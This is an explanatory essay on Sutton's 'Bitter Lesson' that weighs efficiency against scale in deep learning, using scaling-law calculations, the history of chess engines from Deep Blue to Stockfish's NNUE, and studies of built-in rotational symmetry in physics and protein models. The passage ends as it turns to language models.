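# Efficiency and scale in deep learning: Sutton's bitter lesson and the case for cheaper techniques

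## Sutton's essay and the meaning of a trade-off

Most present-day artificial intelligence uses deep learning, which relies on neural networks. These are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program feeds examples to the network and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch, until the outputs are good. Developers who want a better network can pay for more calculation, with more chips or longer runs, which is called scaling. They can also look for a method that gets more out of each calculation, which is called efficiency. Researchers disagree about how much efficiency matters when calculation keeps getting cheaper, and about whether it competes with scaling at all.

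Much of the disagreement goes back to Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, dated 13 March 2019. Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and reward.

### The argument of the essay

Sutton's argument rests on the exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation over decades, which he treats as a generalization of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Research projects are short enough that their members tend to work as if they will always have the computer they have now. On that assumption, building their knowledge of the problem into a system is one of the few ways left to improve it. But a little after a project ends, far more compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model) becomes available,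 and methods that can use it overtake the others.

Sutton supports this with four observations about the history of AI:

1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

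Sutton's examples come from four fields. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search succeeded in Go about twenty years later, in programs that also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did much more calculation beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

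Sutton argues that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Search tries many possibilities and keeps the best, while learning adjusts a system to data or experience. With more compute, a chess program can look further ahead and a network can train on more examples. Sutton therefore advises researchers to build in only "meta-methods", the procedures by which a system can find out for itself how to represent space, objects or other agents. He thinks researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent these things because the contents of minds are endlessly complex.

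This evidence is suggestive but fairly thin. Sutton chose the four fields, gives no measurements, and does not look for cases where built-in knowledge remained competitive. He also does not specify how long the long run is, which makes the third observation hard to refute.

### Knowledge, computation and efficiency

Sutton's essay contrasts human knowledge with computation, not efficiency with scale. He writes that search succeeded at Go once people applied it "effectively at scale", and the general pattern has two conditions: massive computation becomes available, and somebody finds a way to use it well. The second condition matters because extra compute achieves nothing without a method that can use it, and a way of searching or learning that needs less computation is such a method.

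Sutton's objection covers attempts to save compute by building in human knowledge. Go researchers did this when they used human understanding of the game to reduce the search their programs needed. The objection does not apply to a faster way to multiply large matrices, which involves no knowledge of Go or of anything else outside arithmetic.

Convolution falls between the two. A convolutional network applies one small filter at every position in an image instead of learning separate parameters for each. This saves a lot of calculation, but it also builds in the knowledge that a cat looks much the same in the left corner of a picture as in the right. Sutton mentions convolution only as a small remnant in modern vision systems. Still, by his account, this piece of human knowledge had survived decades of growth in compute, so the difference between a general method and a specialized one is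 probably a matter of degree.

Many readers took a cruder lesson from the essay. Casado (2025), in *Bitter Economics*, an article for investors, presents it as a choice between clever algorithms, clever engineering and brute-force compute, and says compute is the right one. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) connects the essay with a popular slogan, "Scale Is All You Need", and argues that scale is necessary but cannot by itself explain recent progress or direct future work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reflecting on an interview with Sutton, came closer to the text. In the transcript published by Web Directions as *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, he says the point is to find techniques that "most effectively and scalably leverage compute", not to use as much compute as possible. On this reading, an efficient general method applies the bitter lesson, provided that it stays efficient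 as compute budgets grow.

### Has compute kept getting cheaper?

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP for training AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It lists 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 (2019) and 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 (2020), both OpenAI language models. GPT-3 took about 660,000 times as much compute to train as AlexNet, less than eight years later.

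Price-performance is the amount of compute a dollar buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it in FLOP per second per dollar, dividing the speed of a graphics chip, or GPU, the usual hardware for neural networks, by its inflation-adjusted price. In an earlier study of GPUs, Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled about every two and a half years. The pace has since picked up. Epoch AI estimates that between 2023 and 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year, a doubling every 1.7 years. That estimate uses peak speeds from specification sheets, and real workloads may gain less. Price-performance was also nearly flat until mid-2024, then rose very fast as a new generation of Nvidia chips took over.

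So the premise has held, but it explains less of the growth in computation than Sutton's wording suggests. Training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and according to Epoch AI's database, most of that growth came from higher spending. For large models since 2018, Epoch AI splits the yearly growth into faster chips (a factor of 1.41), more chips (1.69) and longer training runs (1.53). Sutton wrote that massively more computation "inevitably becomes available", but a good part of it became available because companies decided to pay for it.

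Prices can also rise for a while. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) records that the rental price of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Late in 2026, rental rates were falling and some servers were unsold, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. Such a short rise does not change the decades-long decline in prices, but a laboratory that needs chips now must pay the current price.

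Advocates of efficiency, some of them under the name Green AI, argue that cheaper methods lower the cost of research, let more people build and examine models, and use less energy. The largest AI computing sites now draw as much power as a medium-sized city. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) describes the worry that, if investment keeps growing as it has, only governments and corporations will be able to train and use the leading systems. Just running the largest models already takes several GPUs. These concerns are compatible with Sutton's view, since one can believe that general methods work best in the long run and still want university departments to be able to afford them.

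### What a scaling law says about savings

A model uses compute in training and in inference. Training sets the parameters, mostly in one long run that takes a lot of compute. Inference runs the trained model, and it uses compute again for every question a user sends.

For the main stage of training, called pretraining, researchers have found that results follow a fairly regular curve. They measure a language model by its pretraining loss, which is how badly it predicts unseen text, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this loss from compute, model size or data. The version that matters here is

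L = A·C^(−α) + L0

where L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. L0 is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the reducible part of the loss, and α governs how quickly it shrinks. Gundlach and colleagues use A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L0 = 1.7, values that come from research on how to divide a training budget between model size and data.

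Suppose the old method would need ten times the training compute to match a new technique. The new technique then has a compute-equivalent gain of ten. Replacing C with 10C in the formula multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.155), or about 0.70, which is a cut of about 30%.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, old method | Reducible loss, new technique |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.416 | 0.291 |
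| 10^23 | 0.291 | 0.204 |
| 10^24 | 0.204 | 0.143 |

A developer who keeps the compute budget at 10^23 FLOP moves across the row, from 0.291 to 0.204. A developer who is satisfied with 0.291 can reach it with 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the compute. The technique is the same in both cases, and the formula doesn't determine which option a developer will choose.

The returns also diminish in absolute terms, because each tenfold gain removes 30% of the reducible loss that remains. Halving that loss takes nearly ninety times the compute. These figures depend heavily on the exponent. Under an older fit that Gundlach and colleagues also try, with α = 0.057, the same tenfold technique cuts the reducible loss by only about 12%.

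Loss is an imperfect stand-in for what people want from a model. Gundlach and colleagues fit scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to an S-shaped function of loss. As loss falls, scores barely move at first, then climb steeply, then flatten out. A 30% cut in loss could therefore raise scores a great deal or hardly at all, depending on where on the curve it falls. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their model applies to systems that train on their own synthetic data or by reinforcement learning, where the aim is no longer just to predict human text.

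Savings at inference can bring larger gains than savings in training. The cost of running a model depends mainly on its number of parameters, so a user who can run models at a tenth of the cost can afford one ten times larger. If its developer also gives it ten times the data, the larger model takes about a hundred times the training compute, which halves the reducible loss by the formula above. The user relies on training that somebody else paid for, and the benefit is limited by the size of the largest model in existence.

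Inference compute can also improve results directly, for instance when a model works through a problem at greater length before it answers. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), performance usually rises predictably with extra inference compute over a substantial range, and then the returns diminish. Gundlach and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that training and inference compute can substitute for each other, so that doubling one makes up for halving the other. If that is right, a technique that reduces the compute needed for inference can partly replace a larger training run.

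### Three meanings of a trade-off

People who speak of a trade-off between efficiency and scale may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

They may mean that the two compete for researchers' time. Sutton wrote of human knowledge and computation that "time spent on one is time not spent on the other", and the same is true here. A team that spends a year on a faster algorithm can't spend that year gathering data or getting a bigger cluster to work. How much it gives up depends on the team. An academic group with eight GPUs gives up very little, because it would not have built the cluster anyway. Sutton's further complaint, that built-in knowledge complicates methods and makes them less suited to general computation, applies to some efficient techniques but not others.

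They may mean that a more efficient method reduces the number of chips needed. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of such a method. The researchers trained game-playing programs on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari video games, showed each program how much compute it was using, and let it control when to compute. With the same training budget, these programs did better on 75% of the games and used a third of the compute on average. Orenstein and colleagues suggest that the saving could lower energy use or free up compute for other processes such as planning. If it goes to planning, the hardware stays as busy as before, and the same number of chips is needed.

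Or they may mean that efficiency raises the return on hardware and so encourages people to buy more. Economists would call the two complements, in which case there is strictly no trade-off. Recent figures in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* are consistent with this. Agentic inference capacity, the capacity to run AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was still increasing its compute spending fourfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This does not show that efficiency caused the spending, since demand was growing for other reasons too, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that better methods make hardware superfluous.

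Measured by loss alone, a technique that multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every budget makes the next chip slightly less useful. Under the scaling law, doubling the number of chips cuts the reducible loss by about 10% with or without the technique. But the technique has already made the reducible loss smaller, so 10% of it is a smaller amount.

The return on hardware rises only if some other condition also holds. The owner may be selling output, in which case a chip that produces twice as many tokens can earn twice as much, as long as the price of tokens doesn't fall. A small drop in loss may be worth a lot of money if it moves a model up the steep part of the S-curve. Or the technique may be scale-dependent, working better at larger budgets, so that whoever has the most compute benefits most. For example, if a technique's compute-equivalent gain grows by a factor of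 about 1.6 with every tenfold increase in compute, the effective exponent rises from 0.155 to 0.186, and each tenfold increase then removes about 35% of the reducible loss instead of 30%.

### Four questions about any technique

Whether efficiency and scale are rivals therefore has to be settled technique by technique, and four questions do most of the work.

A technique can reduce FLOP, memory use or waiting time without reducing the other two. It also matters whether the saving comes in training or in inference, and whether it depends on human knowledge of a domain, because Sutton expected savings based on such knowledge to level off.

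A threefold saving on Atari games may shrink, stay the same or grow in a model that uses a billion times as much compute, and the only way to find out is to measure it at several compute budgets.

Developers can use the saving from a more efficient technique to reduce their bill, or put it back into a larger model, more data or more inference. The formula allows any of these uses, so the only way to tell how developers used the saving is to look at what they did.

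A technique that lowers the price of a given level of performance makes it available to people who could not afford it before (the access effect). At the same time, it can improve the performance that any fixed budget buys, including the budgets of the few companies that train the most capable models (the performance effect).

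## Chess engines from Deep Blue to Stockfish

Chess is Sutton's first example, and programmers have published enough about their engines to check it in some detail. A chess engine has two main parts. The search works through sequences of moves and replies, and the evaluation function scores each position where the search stops. Both share the same limited thinking time, so a more careful evaluation leaves time for fewer positions, and designers must decide how much calculation to do for each one.

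### Deep Blue in 1997

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, used alpha-beta search, which skips some replies without ever making the final choice worse. Suppose White has a move that guarantees a score of at least +0.5. The program then tries a second move and finds a Black reply that lowers the score to −1. It can reject the second move without checking the remaining replies, because Black will play that reply or a better one.

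If every position has 35 legal moves, a full search of eight moves (four by each side) ends in about 2.3 trillion positions. Alpha-beta search has to examine only about 3 million of them if it always tries the best move first. That is about twice the square root of the full number, so the saving grows with the depth of the search. Alpha-beta also works for other two-player games, which makes it an efficient general method.

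Deep Blue's speed came from hardware that could only play chess. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, describes them in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*. For the 1997 match, IBM installed 480 of them in a 30-node supercomputer, which searched about 200 million positions per second. Each chip had its own move generator, with one cell for each square of the board and wiring that followed how the pieces move.

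Hsu doubted that speed alone would be enough. Deep Thought, an earlier machine from the same project, played at grandmaster level in tournaments but not in matches, where a human opponent has time to find and exploit a computer's weaknesses. Hsu therefore set out to put every evaluation term from the chess books on the chip, then add terms for every known weakness of computers. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, the team redesigned the evaluation function, expanding it from around 6,400 features to over 8,000.

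Deep Blue is a weaker example of the bitter lesson than Sutton suggests. Massive search was probably necessary, but Deep Blue also contained a great deal of hand-written chess knowledge, and Sutton notes that learning did not play a big role in it. The match is not evidence of how well the same search would have done with a crude evaluation function.

### AlphaZero and Leela

AlphaZero, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, was a cleaner test. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, gave it only the rules of each game. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's outcome. Its search, Monte Carlo tree search, explores one line of play at a time. It favors moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that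 it has not yet tried often.

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Training adjusted the network to bring its outcome estimates closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to the moves the search had rated highest. The improved network made the search stronger, which in turn produced better games for further training.

In chess, AlphaZero played Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers develop, which then still had a hand-written evaluation function. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, and it still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told reporters that AlphaZero was "a thousand times more efficient" than handcrafted engines in brute-force calculation, according to VentureBeat.

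That comparison counts only positions, and AlphaZero did far more calculation on each one. Both programs had 44 processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, which Stockfish could not have used. Generating the training games took another 5,000 TPUs about nine hours, which would have taken a single TPU around five years. AlphaZero replaced human knowledge with learning, as Sutton would have predicted, but it needed a great deal of computation to do so.

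Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, follows the same approach. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (cp4space, 2021) gives its speed as 40,000 positions per second, compared with about 100 million for Stockfish with its old evaluation function. By 2020 the two engines were close to equal in strength. Leela beat Stockfish in a 200-game final that year (*Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*), but Stockfish 11 beat Leela in the rival Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) (Chess for All Ages, 2020).

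### How NNUE makes a network cheap

On 6 August 2020 the Stockfish team added a third kind of evaluation function, a neural network small enough to run on an ordinary processor. Yu Nasu had introduced the design in 2018 for shogi, or Japanese chess, and the programmer Hisayori Noda, known as nodchip, brought it to Stockfish. The design is called NNUE, the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network".

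The network takes in two descriptions of a position, one from the point of view of each king. Each description has 41,024 inputs, and nearly all of them stand for a combination such as "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". An input is 1 if the combination is on the board and 0 if it isn't. For each of the king's 64 squares, there are 640 inputs for the other pieces (10 types on 64 squares) and one unused input left over from shogi, which gives 64 × 641 = 41,024.

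The first layer turns each description into 256 numbers. It stores a column of 256 weights for every input, about 10.5 million weights in all, which the two descriptions share. The result is the sum of the columns whose inputs are 1, plus a constant. A program can calculate this sum in several ways:

| Method | Columns per description | Operations for both |
|---|---|---|
| Go through every column | 41,024 | 21,004,288 |
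| Add the columns of the pieces on the board | up to 30 | up to 15,360 |
| Update the last result after an ordinary move | 2 | 1,024 |
| Update the last result after a capture | 3 | 1,536 |

If White has a king on g1 and moves a knight from f3 to e5, the program updates its existing 256 numbers for White by subtracting the column for the knight on f3 and adding the column for the knight on e5. It does the same for Black, where the piece counts as an enemy knight. When the search takes the move back, the program reverses these steps. If a king moves, every input in that king's description changes, so the program has to add up that side's columns again.

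This trick doesn't work for the later layers, because nearly all their inputs may change after a move. Nasu's design therefore keeps them tiny. They reduce the 512 numbers to 32, then to another 32, and then to a single score, which requires 512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 17,440 weights. In total, the network takes about 18,500 operations to process an ordinary move, less than a thousandth of the 21 million that the naive method needs.

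Most of that reduction comes from skipping the zeros. If the program skipped them but added up all the pieces afresh each time, it would need up to about 32,800 operations, and updating removes a little under half of these. Updating probably saves a larger share of the time, because the later layers use 8-bit integers, which a processor can handle many at a time.

Programmers had updated evaluations in this way for years. Deep Blue's chips kept a running score for the placement of the pieces. In *Don't understand NNUE*, a forum thread that lucasart started in 2020, the chess programmer H. G. Muller pointed out that the first layer amounts to 256 tables of piece values that depend on the king's square, and that single tables of this kind were already well known. NNUE added more tables and learned their contents from data. It saves computation because a chess move changes very little on the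 board, which has no bearing on which positions are good. As with convolution in image networks, the human knowledge is in the network's structure and the rest comes from training.

### What the network gained

NNUE roughly halved Stockfish's speed. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* gives the new rate as more than 50 million positions per second. Stockfish still played much better because it evaluated each position more accurately.

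Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two tests of the new evaluation function against the old one. In 60,000 very fast games on a single processor thread, the new version scored 63% of the available points, a gain of 92.8 on the Elo rating scale for chess players. In 40,000 games with twice the time and eight threads, or roughly sixteen times the compute, it gained 89.5 Elo.

The advantage held up over a sixteenfold increase in compute and may have grown. The new version won 2.8 times as many games as it lost in the first test and 4.8 times as many in the second. Draws, which tend to compress Elo differences, were more common in the longer games. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12, the first release with NNUE, was about 130 Elo points stronger than its predecessor.

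The early networks learned from Stockfish's old evaluation function. Stockfish searched millions of positions to moderate depth, and the networks learned to predict the resulting scores without a search. They therefore learned some of the knowledge that people had written into Stockfish. For Stockfish 14, the team combined billions of positions that Leela had evaluated with billions from Stockfish. By version 18, released in January 2026, the team could train on more than 100 billion positions of Leela data.

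The small NNUE network that runs on a laptop depends on a lot of compute that other people have already used to prepare its training data. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* explains that one or a few people could train a good network within days. But cp4space estimates that preparing the data takes orders of magnitude more calculation than training on it, because every item requires a search with thousands of evaluations.

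Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation function for three more years. At first it used the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material and used the old function otherwise. This was faster and gained about 20 Elo. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) shows that the developers had removed the old function by July 2023, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it. That version had a second, smaller network for positions that were easy to decide. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, dropped the second network because it had underperformed in some positions.

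### Does Stockfish contradict the bitter lesson?

In *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, Drew Breunig (2025) accepts Leela as a true example of the lesson but argues that Stockfish beat it by departing from the lesson. In his account, the Stockfish team borrowed Leela's deep-learning techniques, trained a network hundreds of times smaller, and put it into a conventional program with a better search. He writes that they "utterly rejected scaling laws" and produced an engine that can run on a phone. He advises treating compute as a constraint and using specialized models and hand-written logic where they work.

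Stockfish had already beaten Leela in a major championship before it adopted NNUE. The NNUE design came from shogi, and the first training data came from Stockfish itself. The developers were also open to larger networks, and the one in Stockfish 14 was bigger than its predecessor.

The more important objection is that NNUE replaced human knowledge with learning. For decades programmers had improved the evaluation function by hand. A network trained on millions of positions then overtook their work, and three years later they deleted it. This fits Sutton's account of built-in knowledge closely. The efficiency of the network also kept a massive search affordable:

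| Engine | Hardware in play | Positions per second | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 480 chess chips | 200 million | hand-written |
| Stockfish, against AlphaZero | 44 processor cores | 60 million | hand-written |
| AlphaZero | 4 TPUs and 44 cores | 60,000 | large network |
| Stockfish with NNUE, 2020 | ordinary processor | over 50 million | small network |
| Stockfish 18, 2026 | highest-end processors | over 500 million | small network |

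The hardware differs too much to compare the speeds directly, but Stockfish still benefits from more computing power. Stockfish 17.1 removed a limit of 1,024 threads so that users could run the engine on whatever machine they had.

Breunig's claim about specialization is better supported. AlphaZero used the same algorithm for three games, while Stockfish's search is full of refinements for chess. Stockfish uses a learned network to judge positions, but people still choose much of the network's input, and human ideas about chess have returned to it. Version 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and version 19 added features for pairs of pawns. The developers found that such additions still help, even with a hundred billion training positions available.

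Stockfish is evidence against the slogan that the biggest model wins, but it does little to undermine Sutton's claim about search and learning, because it relies heavily on both.

### Engines in 2026

Stockfish remains the strongest engine. In April 2026 it beat a newer program called Reckless by 59 to 41 in the final of TCEC's 29th season. It was Stockfish's 19th title and its 12th in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela missed the final for the first time in many seasons. It had lost the previous six finals with scores between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100, according to *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), a forum thread.

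Leela needs far more expensive equipment to get that close. In a January 2026 thread, *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments*, one user, Jouni Uski, put the price of Leela's eight high-end graphics cards at about €20,000 and roughly estimated that a €500 processor gives Stockfish the same performance. A graphics card wouldn't help Stockfish, because its network is too small to justify the time it takes to send work to the card.

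Improvements to Stockfish have also reduced the compute needed for a given quality of analysis. Someone who upgraded from version 14 to version 17 could analyze games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality, a compute-equivalent gain of about six at inference. Owners of large servers can use this gain to search deeper, but most players need much less computing power. Stockfish is free, and even on old or low-end hardware it is stronger than any human. It has run with NNUE in ordinary web browsers since Lichess added version 13.

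## Human knowledge in language and scientific models

Stockfish's developers could delete their hand-written evaluation function once a learned network outperformed it. Language and scientific models rarely allow such a clean comparison, because human knowledge can also enter through the design of the network, the choice of training examples, or the text a model learns from. Within weeks of Sutton's essay, critics made this point, suspecting that AI researchers had moved human knowledge elsewhere instead of removing it.

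### Early replies to the essay

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He began with convolution, which builds into an image network the knowledge that objects can appear anywhere in the frame. He thought that learning this from data would require many orders of magnitude more computation. He also pointed out that people choose the network and the training regime and label the images. One network had read a stop sign with tape on it as a speed limit sign, a mistake no human makes, because people know that stop signs are red. Engineers could program a stage that handles color properly, or they could assemble a huge training set that teaches it. Brooks thought the second option built in just as much knowledge as the first, and he called it "sleight of hand" not to count that work. He wanted researchers to compare solutions by everything they use,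 including human ingenuity, and by their carbon emissions.

Sutton's essay gives a partial answer by allowing researchers to design how a system learns, so a better training regime doesn't count against the lesson. Labels are harder to reconcile with it because they contain what people know about the pictures.

The history of convolution partly supports Sutton. *Bias is the Absence of Data*, a blog essay, recounts how convolutional networks did better on limited data, while vision transformers, which learn from data how the patches of an image relate, did better when developers had much more of it. But the essay calls this story "an epic told by the data-rich". Good training data is still scarce for optical flow, the task of tracking motion between video frames, and that scarcity continues to shape network design. Brooks was right that built-in knowledge saves computation, but developers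 with enough images were willing to do without that knowledge.

His forecast about hardware was less accurate. He cited computer architects who thought the doubling time for computation on a chip was lengthening from one year to twenty, but price-performance has since doubled much faster than every twenty years. His complaint that only very large companies could afford to train many of the networks of the day has held up better.

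Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thought Sutton had neglected data. His argument, reported in *Import AI 143* (Clark, 2019), started from the trade-off between bias and variance. A model that makes few assumptions can fit almost any pattern, including the accidents of a small sample. Stronger assumptions reduce the number of examples a model needs, but the model goes wrong if they are false. Researchers can leave out most assumptions when they have plenty of data, but when they have too little, Welling wrote, they need human knowledge "to fill the gaps". His example was self-driving cars, which he thought would need some built-in understanding of physics.

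The scarcity of some kinds of data is hard to address from Sutton's essay. Its premise is that computation gets cheaper, but cheaper computation doesn't produce recordings of rare traffic accidents. Computation can produce useful data only where a program can simulate the world accurately, as AlphaZero could with chess. Sutton has since argued that an AI system should collect its own data by acting in the world.

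The writer Michael Nielsen reports the physicists' objection in his notes on Sutton's essay. He quotes Kyle Cranmer, a high-energy physicist, on lattice field theory, in which researchers calculate the behavior of quantum fields on a grid of points. Cranmer called such problems close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning, though deep learning works on them once researchers enforce the symmetries of the physics. Without the symmetries, the required data and compute seem to grow enormously, perhaps exponentially. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically.

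Sutton included symmetries among the things he considered too complex to describe simply. But nine numbers describe a rotation completely, and the laws of physics hold exactly whichever way a molecule faces. If any built-in knowledge remains useful as compute grows, knowledge of rotational symmetry is likely to.

### What it means to build in a symmetry

Suppose two forces push on an object. By Newton's second law, its acceleration is the sum of the forces divided by its mass. If somebody turns the whole scene by 90 degrees, the forces and the acceleration turn with it. A function is equivariant if turning its input always turns its output in the same way.

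Ordinary neural networks don't have this property. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) describes a single layer that takes seven numbers (three for each force and one for the mass) and returns three for the acceleration. It has 21 weights and three constants. Training can set these to any values, including some that add part of the mass to the sideways part of the acceleration. The next step in many networks, which replaces negative numbers with zero, also breaks the symmetry. In two dimensions, this step leaves the point (1, 1) unchanged. Rotating the point by 180 degrees gives (−1, −1), which the step should also leave unchanged but instead turns into (0, 0).

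A designer can rule out such errors. For instance, the network could calculate two multipliers from quantities that don't change under rotation, such as the mass, the strengths of the forces and the angle between them. It would then return the first force times one multiplier plus the second force times the other. Whatever the multipliers are, the answer rotates with the forces. Newton's law is the case where both multipliers equal one divided by the mass.

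The alternative is data augmentation, in which the developer trains the ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of the examples. This takes no new measurements, but some of the training goes toward learning about rotation, and the network learns the rule only approximately.

### A test across a thousandfold range of compute

Cranmer's remark suggests that equivariance should save both data and compute, while Sutton would expect the advantage to fade. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this at Qualcomm in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. A network had to use two successive moments to predict where every corner of every object would be at the next one.

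They compared a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a transformer redesigned so that rotations, reflections and shifts of its input carry over to its output. They trained both with budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP and tried several model sizes at each budget. The equivariant network had roughly half the loss of the standard one throughout. With C for training compute, the fitted scaling laws were

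L = 1.03·C^(−0.268) for the standard transformer, and

L = 0.14·C^(−0.236) for the equivariant one.

The equivariant network's compute-equivalent gain over the standard transformer follows from these formulas.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, standard (millionths) | Loss, equivariant (millionths) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 53 | 23 | 21 |
| 10^17 | 29 | 14 | 16 |
| 10^18 | 15 | 7.9 | 12 |
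| 10^19 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 9 |

If the decline in the last column continued, the advantage would disappear at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times what the largest language models of 2024 used. But the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap almost completely, so the decline may not be real. Brehmer and colleagues describe the benefit as approximately constant over the range they tested and make no claim about larger amounts of compute.

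A more immediate problem is that two models with the same nominal FLOP could differ as much as tenfold in training time. The equivariant network does about ten times as many operations per parameter, and its software splits them into many small steps that leave the GPU partly idle. The slower training could cancel the whole gain at the largest compute budget, at least until someone writes better software.

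In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the compute at 10^18 FLOP and varied the amount of distinct data by a factor of 100,000. With little data, the equivariant network performed far better than a standard transformer trained without augmentation. When they added augmentation and trained the standard transformer on the same scenes thousands of times, it needed no more data than the equivariant one. So a group with few measurements can use what it knows about rotation either by building it into the network or by augmenting the data for a standard one.

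Even the standard transformer had some built-in knowledge, since both networks moved each object as a single rigid piece. This gave substantially better results than predicting each corner separately.

### AlphaFold and the tests that followed

DeepMind's AlphaFold systems predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 describes each part of a protein in its own local frame of reference, so its prediction can't depend on the whole molecule's orientation. AlphaFold 3, which appeared in 2024, works directly on atomic coordinates without these local frames, and its developers trained it on structures in random orientations. According to Brehmer and colleagues, the developers had found that equivariant designs offered no benefit.

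Other developers followed. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes a general move toward augmentation, especially for models that generate molecules or materials from large datasets. Developers are choosing augmentation because it performs about as well, is much simpler to program, and uses less compute.

This looks like the bitter lesson again, except that AlphaFold 3's developers still used their knowledge that a protein's orientation doesn't matter. They moved that knowledge from the architecture to the data by rotating the training examples, much as Brooks had described in 2019.

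Newer experiments have reopened the question of where human knowledge belongs. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks on 34 million examples to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. They compared an unconstrained network with three that had symmetry built in. One used distances and angles, another passed vectors between atoms, and the most elaborate used more detailed geometric quantities. In general, error fell faster with added compute in networks that treated symmetry more elaborately. This held in GPU-hours as well as in FLOP, so the equivariant networks' slower use of hardware did not cancel the benefit.

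On this evidence, built-in symmetry is a scale-dependent technique whose compute-equivalent gain grows with the compute budget, and Sutton's claim that the benefit of built-in knowledge levels off does not hold for this task. However, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out standard transformers because larger ones were unstable to train. The unconstrained network they used instead got worse when they added layers, so its weakness may explain some of the gap. They also tested only models small enough to fit on one GPU.

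Researchers have also tried to put the symmetry into the training objective. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) presents a generic transformer whose objective rewards internal representations that rotate with the molecule. It improved more with scale than transformers trained with augmentation. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried a simpler penalty for breaking the symmetry, but it didn't match an equivariant architecture. *Zatom-1* (2026) introduces a model of molecules and materials without built-in equivariance, and also tests an equivariant version on molecules. The equivariant version learned faster and scored higher, contrary to the consensus that had formed since AlphaFold 3.

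It is still unclear whether it is better to build the symmetry into the architecture or teach it through data augmentation, and the answer probably depends on the task. None of these results suggests that developers are better off ignoring the symmetry.

### The loophole in language models

Nobody has a formula for English the way physicists have one for rotation, and attempts to write down its rules did badly against statistical methods. Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of speech recognition, joked that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. Language models seem to prove his point, since they contain no hand-written grammar and improve with more compute.

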